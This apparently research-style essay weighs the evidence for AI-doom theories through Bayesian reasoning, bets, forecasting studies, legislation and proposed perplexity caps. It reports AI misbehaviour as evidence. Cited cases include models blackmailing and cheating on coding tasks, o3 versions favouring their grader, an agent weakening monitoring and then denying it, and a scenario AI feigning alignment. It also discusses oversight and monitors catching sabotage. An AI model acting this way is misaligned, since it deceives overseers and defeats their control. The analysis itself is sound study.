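Suppose someone gives the pessimists' theory a 20% chance of being true, and then an event occurs that had a 40% chance if the theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The theory's probability rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.16), or 33%. If the event had been 40% likely either way, the theory's probability would have stayed at 20%, however well the event seemed to fit the theory.

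A theory can gain from an event only if it would have lost from the event's absence. In the first example, if the event hadn't happened, the 20% would have fallen to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.64), or about 16%. So people who say that events have made them more worried are admitting that other events would have made them less worried. (They may also have become more worried by thinking, as a mathematician can learn something without observing anything. But then they should say so, and not cite events.)

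In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behavior by AI models, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and driving users to delusion, and say their theory of "alien drives" predicts exactly this. Suppose such a list was 90% likely if they are right and 60% likely if they are wrong. Someone who gave the theory a 20% chance should then raise that to 27% after seeing the list. If there had been no such behavior to list, they should have lowered it to 6%, because that outcome was four times as likely if the theory is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that a model's friendliness is weak evidence because developers trained it to seem friendly. Their two claims can both be true, since most friendly models still occasionally do something strange, but a complete absence of strange behavior should have lowered their confidence in the theory.

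Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is human rather than alien. For example, the model that called itself "MechaHitler" took its name from a person. S.K. offers GPT-4o as a counterexample, because it developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit. Neither side had written down in advance what would count as alien, so each can cite almost any new odd behavior as evidence for its own theory. Popper wanted scientists to avoid this problem by agreeing on the criteria first.

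Chatbots have been easy to control, which is better evidence for the critics. Suppose that in 2015 the pessimists' theory had implied a 30% chance that AIs this good with language would be easy to make friendly, and rival theories had implied 60%. Someone who thought the theory was 20% likely to be true should have lowered that to 11% after seeing such AIs. But nobody recorded such numbers in 2015, and people now disagree about what the theory implied.

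When two theories predict the same behavior, the choice between them depends on how plausible each was beforehand. Barnett and colleagues compare the suspicion that AIs are hiding murderous goals to the suspicion that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is trying to poison the office. The poisoning theory fits the cookies, but it is absurd because people know from long experience that coworkers hardly ever poison anyone. The dispute is about whether AIs resemble coworkers in this respect.

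### Two theories that expect the same things

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is worried about AI, thinks that calling a theory unfalsifiable is shorthand for saying that it makes the same predictions as some rival, so it is a mistake to apply the term to one theory alone. If the pessimists' and optimists' theories make the same predictions about everything until it is too late, no result before then will refute either one. He considers this unfortunate for humanity but irrelevant to which theory is true.

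A reply to 1a3orn makes the same argument with a picture of a dog in a burning room. Someone who warns that the fire will grow, the room will get hotter and the dog will die has made several predictions that people can check. The predictions about the fire and the heat distinguish this person from anyone who thought the fire would go out, but not from someone who agrees that the fire will grow and thinks the dog will somehow be fine.

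Critics can object that a claim is normally called "falsifiable" if it could conflict with a possible observation, whatever rival theories predict. In that sense, Barnett's choice of word was reasonable, and Kokotajlo is describing theories that nobody can yet tell apart. But Kokotajlo's point holds under either definition, because if two theories both lack distinctive predictions, that can't count against only one of them.

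A better objection is that the bolder claim needs more support. Barnett applies this to theories that give doom a high probability, because he thinks the long record of technological progress makes doom improbable to begin with. Someone who starts at 1% needs seven independent observations, each twice as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, to get above 50%, and 14 to get above 99%. Kokotajlo could accept this arithmetic and disagree only about the starting probability. He thinks people who find doom implausible from the start should say so, instead of treating the lack of tests as a further argument against it.

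### Two premises and four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, offer a way to divide that disagreement into parts. They reduce the case for doom to two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here includes near-extinction and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and the period is a few thousand years. Humanity survives if either premise fails, which could happen in four main ways:

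| How humanity survives | Premise that fails | A nearer observation that would make it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: the science is too hard | First | AI stops improving despite more money and computing power |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | First | The major powers agree on a ban and let inspectors in |
| Alignment: the AIs' goals keep them from destroying humanity | Second | Methods that find planted goals find no others in leading models |
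| Oversight: people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Second | Monitors catch nearly all staged sabotage, including by the strongest models |

Doom requires all four layers to fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the ones before it have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Cappelen and colleagues think this puts a burden on skeptics, who usually attack stories of destruction without explaining how humanity will survive. To get the risk below one in a thousand, a skeptic must believe that each layer would work about 82% of the time. That is not obviously unreasonable for the first layer, but for the last it means catching and disabling, over thousands of years, extremely powerful systems that already have destructive goals. Someone who puts doom at 90% has at least as heavy a burden, because they must be about 97% sure that each layer will fail.

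The division also explains why successful predictions about AI have settled so little. The probability of doom is the probability of the first premise multiplied by that of the second. Suppose a worried person gives the premises 60% and 50%, for a 30% chance of doom, and a skeptic gives them 20% and 1%, for a 0.2% chance. If AI then advances so quickly that both become certain of the first premise, their estimates of doom rise to 50% and 1%. The skeptic's estimate is five times as high as before, but the gap between them has grown from about 30 percentage points to 49.

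People worried about AI can claim credit mostly for predictions about the first premise. The reply to 1a3orn lists several that many people rejected about a decade earlier: that AGI would arrive within our lifetimes, that AI research would not collapse again, that systems would be general agents instead of collections of tools, and that companies would race to build them. Another commenter pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had made the main predictions in the 1990s. Kurzweil looks forward to the results, so if he and Yudkowsky both expected powerful AI, we can't tell from its arrival which of them is right about what it will do. This may be one reason accuracy on the early questions of the 2022 tournament had no clear relation to forecasts of extinction.

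### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano was also about the first premise. In late 2021 the two discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano wrote that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI's abilities increase very suddenly, from 30% to perhaps 50%.

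In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the Olympiad certified only Google's result because OpenAI had not officially entered. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

Yudkowsky had given the event twice Christiano's probability, so this is a real case of the two-to-one evidence in the example above. Someone who had thought Yudkowsky 20% likely to have the better model of AI, and Christiano 80%, would raise Yudkowsky's share to 33%. If no AI had won, the result would have favored Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to one. Christiano first suggested that observers might double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own, but then decided that not updating much would be reasonable, because neither of them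 had thought carefully about the question. One commenter proposed a factor of 1.05, which would raise the 20% to just under 21%.

The medal was also weaker evidence of progress than it looked. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that both systems solved the same five problems out of six, and that none of the five was harder than problems AI could already solve. The sixth was exceptionally hard, and neither system solved it. With a more ordinary set of problems, people would have learned more about the limits of the two systems. (Christiano had separately given 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of the four years.)

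None of this bears on whether a powerful AI would kill anyone. Christiano thought the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky had also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could risk being badly wrong. According to Christiano, they found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he had named several things that were more likely on Christiano's view of the future than on his own. One was that the world economy would double within four years at some point before the end of the world, which would take growth of about 19% a year. If that happened and people were still in charge, Yudkowsky's view that the end comes before AI has transformed the economy would look worse. His theory therefore does rule something out, but if the doubling never happens,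 that won't favor him over an economist who expects 2% growth forever. The prediction distinguishes his view from Christiano's but not from that of most skeptics, which fits Kokotajlo's account.

A bet would also be awkward. Christiano was willing to bet on several years of rapid growth before 2045, but he noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before then unless the world was about to end.

### Grading *AI 2027*

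*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025, comes much closer to what Barnett asked for. It describes AI progress in dated steps, so readers can grade it as the dates pass. In one of its two endings, which S.K. cites, an AI pretends to be aligned until it is ready for a confrontation with humanity. In the other, people slow down and keep control.

Before the scenario ends, a grader can mostly check how quickly AI's abilities, computing power and revenue grow. If the real pace is 70% of the scenario's, something due after 24 months should arrive after about 34, and the grader should move the later dates back. But the pace is almost no evidence about whether the AI at the end will be pretending. Even a perfect grade would not decide between the two endings, because both follow from the same earlier events.

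One assumption in the scenario does concern the second premise. S.K. explains that the scenario's developers train their models increasingly to succeed at tasks and less to be helpful, and suggests that real developers may not yet have gone far enough in this direction to produce the AI it describes. If this is right, models should put success ahead of their users' wishes more often as this kind of training increases. The experiment in which later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with their grader is an early result that bears on this prediction. Someone grading the scenario to learn about its ending should give such results more weight than any number of benchmark scores.

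### Predictions about the second premise

Optimists need to make predictions too. *OpenAI could help X-risk by wagering itself* proposes that an AI company make a public claim about its ability to control its AI, worded so that nobody could deny a failure. If the company failed, people would be alarmed enough to make extreme precautions possible, while success would be real evidence that those precautions weren't needed. The post leaves open what the claim should be, and says that probably no company will volunteer, since it would have nothing to gain.

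Barnett and colleagues come close to making such a claim themselves. They believe that developers made language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by finding and fixing problems, and that the same process can keep more powerful systems safe. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that what works on a weak AI will work on one strong enough to overpower humanity. Researchers can test part of this before such an AI exists by taking ten safety methods that work on this year's models, applying them unchanged to next year's, and counting how many still work.

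Suppose the optimists give each method a 90% chance of carrying over and the pessimists give it 50%. If nine of the ten still worked, the result would favor the optimists by about 40 to one, or less if the methods tend to succeed or fail together. If only five worked, it would favor the pessimists by more than 160 to one. After a good result, the pessimists could still say that the last step will be different because none of the earlier models could have won. They might be right, but they should say before the count how much a good result would reassure them.

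## Whether demanding checkable claims distorts the discussion

Some worries are much easier to state as predictions than others, so asking both sides for predictions can favor one of them. Someone who fears an engineered virus can name a death toll and a date, while someone who fears that people will slowly lose control of their institutions can't yet be nearly as specific. A busy legislator will probably give the virus more attention as a result.

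The distortion hypothesis is that if people listen only to claims with resolution criteria, their attention will shift toward harms that are near, discrete and countable by more than the evidence justifies. The shift isn't a distortion if the neglected worries deserved less attention anyway. A worry can be hard to measure because it concerns something subtle or because it has little substance.

### Rigor and relevance

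The psychologist Philip Tetlock describes a trade-off between rigor and relevance in forecasting questions. A judge can settle a rigorous question without asking what its writer meant, but the questions people most want answered are rarely like that. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner give the example of whether another Korean war is coming, which matters enormously, though it is hard to say what would count as being on the way to one. Tetlock's forecasting tournament instead used questions like whether North Korea will test a rocket within three months, which are easy to settle but matter little by themselves. He and Gardner concede that critics could accuse the organizers of measuring unimportant things in order to look scientific.

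Their remedy is to ask many small questions that bear on the big one. If five independent answers each raise the odds of war by a factor of 1.5, together they raise them by a factor of about 7.6. This works less well for AI because the answers to many of the small questions are correlated.

### What forecasting platforms ask about

The conditional trees study provides a rough test of the hypothesis. McCaslin and colleagues sorted the questions from their interviews, and a larger set from forecasting platforms, into four topics. Some questions had more than one topic, so the figures are shares of all the topic labels:

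| Topic | Questions from interviews | Questions from platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of AI | 36% (44) | 48% (191) |
| Social, political and economic | 24% (29) | 33% (131) |
| Alignment | 20% (25) | 12% (47) |
| Concrete harms from AI | 20% (25) | 7% (27) |

The gap in concrete harms is more than four standard errors if the labels are independent, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gaps in alignment and acceleration are about 2.4 standard errors each, and they would look weaker after accounting for several questions coming from the same interview.

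These figures only partly fit the hypothesis. Platforms do favor near, discrete, countable events, but these are mostly milestones, such as an AI passing a test. Concrete harms rank last, though the hypothesis implies they should rank high. Perhaps users have little interest in forecasting a disaster that almost certainly won't happen this year.

Popular forecasting questions tend to be about milestones, so someone who learned about AI risk from them would hear a lot about whether AI will become extremely powerful and much less about whether it would then destroy humanity.

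The comparison is also a flawed test because both sets consist of resolvable questions, so the demand for such questions can't explain why the sets differ. They probably differ because most of the interviewees were experts who were highly concerned about AI and brought up alignment and harm more often than a platform's users do. A better test would compare the fears that interviewees first described with the questions the researchers managed to finish.

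Demanding checkable claims may also favor one side. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that the skeptical superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, while the concerned experts put more value on questions about alignment and advanced abilities. Criteria for alignment are much harder to write than criteria for a death toll. Organizers who keep only the questions with the clearest criteria will therefore tend to drop some that would change worried people's minds.

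### Ratings that never have to resolve

A survey without resolvable questions can show what people worry about when nobody asks them for criteria. In late 2025, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. This is the study in which 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. These five had the highest average severity:

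| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralization of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

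The experts took slow, diffuse harms, such as those from competition and the centralization of power, as seriously as sudden ones, such as those from weapons and cyberattacks. The harm from weapons and cyberattacks can be counted, but competition and centralization involve no single event to count.

The experts also considered a scenario in which governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions. They still put the probability of catastrophe above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. The last three mostly develop slowly, so a government that watched only for sudden disasters could miss them.

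Yet the survey's definition of a catastrophe had thresholds of its own, such as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. They also doubt that the thresholds are equivalent, since "authoritarian lock-in" might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Saeri and colleagues asked experts about the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten areas of harm listed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative covered harm to an AI. The researchers told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Experts found this difficult, so the researchers left the ratings out of their main figures. Any standard form can exclude a worry in this way, whether or not anyone intends to resolve the answers.

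The researchers also asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, without using the severity scale. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only 20th by severity. Disinformation and the loss of a shared reality were among the top five concerns, which suggests that the scale undervalued harms that are hard to count. But competition between developers fell out of the top five, which suggests the opposite. For this question, the experts were choosing among risks outside their own fields and may have picked those they had heard most about.

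A serious weakness of ratings like these is that nobody can score them. In the LEAP survey, which had resolution criteria, the median expert's forecasts implied about a 16% chance that an AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2031. In the Delphi study, experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, with a death threshold 20,000 times as high. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Delphi figure is an average rather than a median and includes intangible harms. Those differences may explain the whole gap, or the Delphi experts may have been less careful because no result could prove them wrong. The ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

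### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislators have a better reason than most people to want countable harms, since a company has to know what the law requires of it. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things:

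- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

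California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes many harms, including most cybercrime, because it counts only single incidents. Gradual disempowerment can happen without injuring anyone, so a company could take every precaution against catastrophic risk as the law defines it while its models took over most of the work of government.

But SB 53 also requires developers to report some incidents in which nobody is hurt. For example, they must report when a model deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The case OpenAI described in October, in which an agent weakened the company's monitoring and then falsely denied it, resembles what this clause covers, though OpenAI could still argue that the risk was not materially higher. The clause shows that legislators can write a usable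 rule about deception without waiting for people to die, though somebody will have to interpret it.

The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk much more broadly, to include harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. The EU still needed a number to decide which models to presume risky, and it chose 10²⁵ computing operations in training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains why this kind of threshold has become less useful. When the EU drafted the law, pretraining, the first stage of training, took 90–99% of the computing, and more pretraining reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now rely heavily on other methods, such as training on data that other models generate, and regulators' counts often leave out the computing these methods use.

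California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If developers build equally capable models with less computing than that, those models will fall outside the definition. The easiest part of the law to check would then no longer identify the systems legislators were worried about.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Scientists find it easier to study effects that are measurable and have happened before, so a government that acts only on strong evidence will tend to miss risks that are hard to measure or unprecedented. The paper also points out that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and of fossil fuels in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

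*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that governments should base rules on the best available evidence and write rules that produce more of it, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more, and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. Rules based on guesses can burden harmless products and miss dangerous ones.

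The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues' proposals include registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, which would also produce evidence. It is harder to decide whether governments should impose expensive restrictions while that evidence is being gathered. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but a government that waits for stronger evidence may act too late.

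A simple example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion disaster if the danger is real. In two years everyone will know whether it is, but if it is real, there is an even chance that the disaster comes first. Let p be the probability that the danger is real. In billions of dollars, the average costs are

Acting now: 1

Waiting: p × (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 1) = 25.5p

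Acting now is cheaper if p is above about 4%. Someone who puts p at 20% should support the rule and someone who puts it at 0.1% should wait, and neither is ignoring the evidence. A legislator who cares only about these costs and wants proof before acting is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that p is below about 4%.

### Probabilities that nobody can explain

If the decision depends on p, somebody has to supply it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state should not impose burdens on people based on a probability that nobody can explain to them. In a liberal democracy, they write, the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This matters most when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. For example, a ban on releasing powerful models openly would mainly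 hurt the people and companies that use them.

They consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify a number:

- Past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing similar enough to AI extinction has ever happened.
- A reliable theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur, and they can also estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
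- Personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as guessing. They point out that forecasters in the 2022 tournament mostly gave the kind of speculative reasons anyone might give, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster.

Their argument is a good reason not to base a law on a survey median alone. But they are asking for explanations, not resolvable predictions. If an expert says only that AI has a 12% chance of causing extinction by 2100, the claim can have precise criteria and still give a voter no reason to believe it. Gradual disempowerment has no agreed criteria, but those who warn of it explain at length why they expect it. By the standard of legitimacy, legislators should give more weight to that explained worry than to the unexplained 12% estimate.

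One can also object that leaving AI alone imposes risks on people who never agreed to them, and that a reasonable person can reject the belief that AI is safe, too. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a state needs a stronger justification for restricting people than for leaving them free. This reply is plausible for most commerce, but less so for a business that might kill bystanders.

Hickman (2024), then working for Metaculus, replied to the essay in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman mainly argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that claims made in words are harder to interpret precisely than numbers. For example, 23 NATO officers differed widely in how they understood various expressions of probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also make such verbal claims when they call one risk "negligible" and say that restricting AI would increase the danger. Hickman asks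 how large that increase would be.

One of Hickman's examples accidentally provides a good argument for using numbers. A skeptic thinks AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The same skeptic gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers can't all be right, because futures with the attack would alone contribute 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, to the overall risk, which is ten times the skeptic's total. If the skeptic had said only that AI was very unlikely to destroy humanity but that a huge cyberattack would be worrying, nobody could have found the mistake.

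Hickman also thinks watching a forecast change is useful. On Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine was 34% on December 15, 2021, and 45% on January 28. On February 9, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Two days later the forecast reached 70%, and on February 24 Russia invaded. This is good evidence that forecasts of unusual events can be informative. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2100, because the Ukraine forecasters could follow an army's movements and had their answer within eleven weeks.

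Hickman argues in reply that policymakers should care less about the exact probability of doom than about the events that would come before it. The reply doesn't directly address what a state may impose on people because of a forecast, but this argument partly answers the problem of legitimacy, because a government can explain a rule more easily by pointing to a large cyberattack than by citing a survey. The argument works only for dangers that give a visible warning.

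### Limiting AI by its perplexity

The newest attempt to make a worry measurable is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes 2026). Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

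The suggested yardstick is more definite. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed eight days earlier that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at position i, then over N words

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct next token (a word or part of a word) a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8. The loss is the logarithmic score that forecasting sites use, averaged over all tokens, with the sign reversed. Perplexity is about as checkable as a measure can be, because every prediction resolves immediately.

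A measure like this is attractive because other measures are failing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI needs for AI research are getting harder to measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal, in which companies would agree on shared caps, defined by loss among other measures. They would go past a cap only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone.

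Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's reply, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and companies could use the extra time to find better ways to train models. Lorica also gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. A limit on loss would have treated them the same because they had roughly the same loss, even though their capability scores were 127 and 149.

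Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If this also held for the leading companies' private models, a perfectly enforced cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially because companies under a cap would have to improve their models in other ways.

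A limit on something measurable can change what companies build as well as what people discuss, which is worse than the distortion hypothesis predicts. In the experiment on o3, versions from later in a reinforcement learning run sided more with their grader. If a cap on perplexity led companies to do more reinforcement learning of this kind, they might end up with models that are more likely to have goals nobody intended but predict text no better, so checking their perplexity would not reveal the problem.

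But the argument also went better than most arguments about AI risk. Hardly anyone could disagree with the principle that people should remain in control, and Downes could complain only that it was empty. Less than two weeks after OpenAI proposed a number, a competitor had published its own data and explained what the number left out, and an outsider had estimated the size of the gap. The same flaw would have been much harder to find in a vague promise to slow down.

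### Keeping what the questions leave out

The easiest remedy for distortion is to publish a list of what each question omits. Saeri and colleagues did this when they explained why they had left AI welfare out of their figures. For a question based on California's definition, the list could include slow losses of influence and frauds too small to count individually. Such lists help careful readers, but headlines will still include only the number, and the lists will leave out dangers nobody has thought of.

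Expert ratings can include harms that have no agreed criteria, as the Delphi study shows. But they take up a lot of the experts' time, and their results depend on how the scale is worded. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their thresholds could move a risk across the 10% line. Experts also get no feedback on whether their ratings were accurate, so those who exaggerate in one survey can do it again in the next.

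Scenarios such as *AI 2027* can show how one change leads to another, which a single forecasting question can't. But readers tend to find a detailed story more convincing than they should. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of coming true. Such a scenario can still be useful for planning if nobody treats it as a forecast.

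Question writers can also put more work into the questions. McCaslin and colleagues did so in a 17-month project and call its high labor cost a primary limitation. They recommend turning only one or two ideas from each interview into finished questions, and perhaps using language models for some of the work. That would make the method affordable to many more organizations. But whoever chose which ideas to keep would probably, under time pressure, pick the ones with the easiest criteria.
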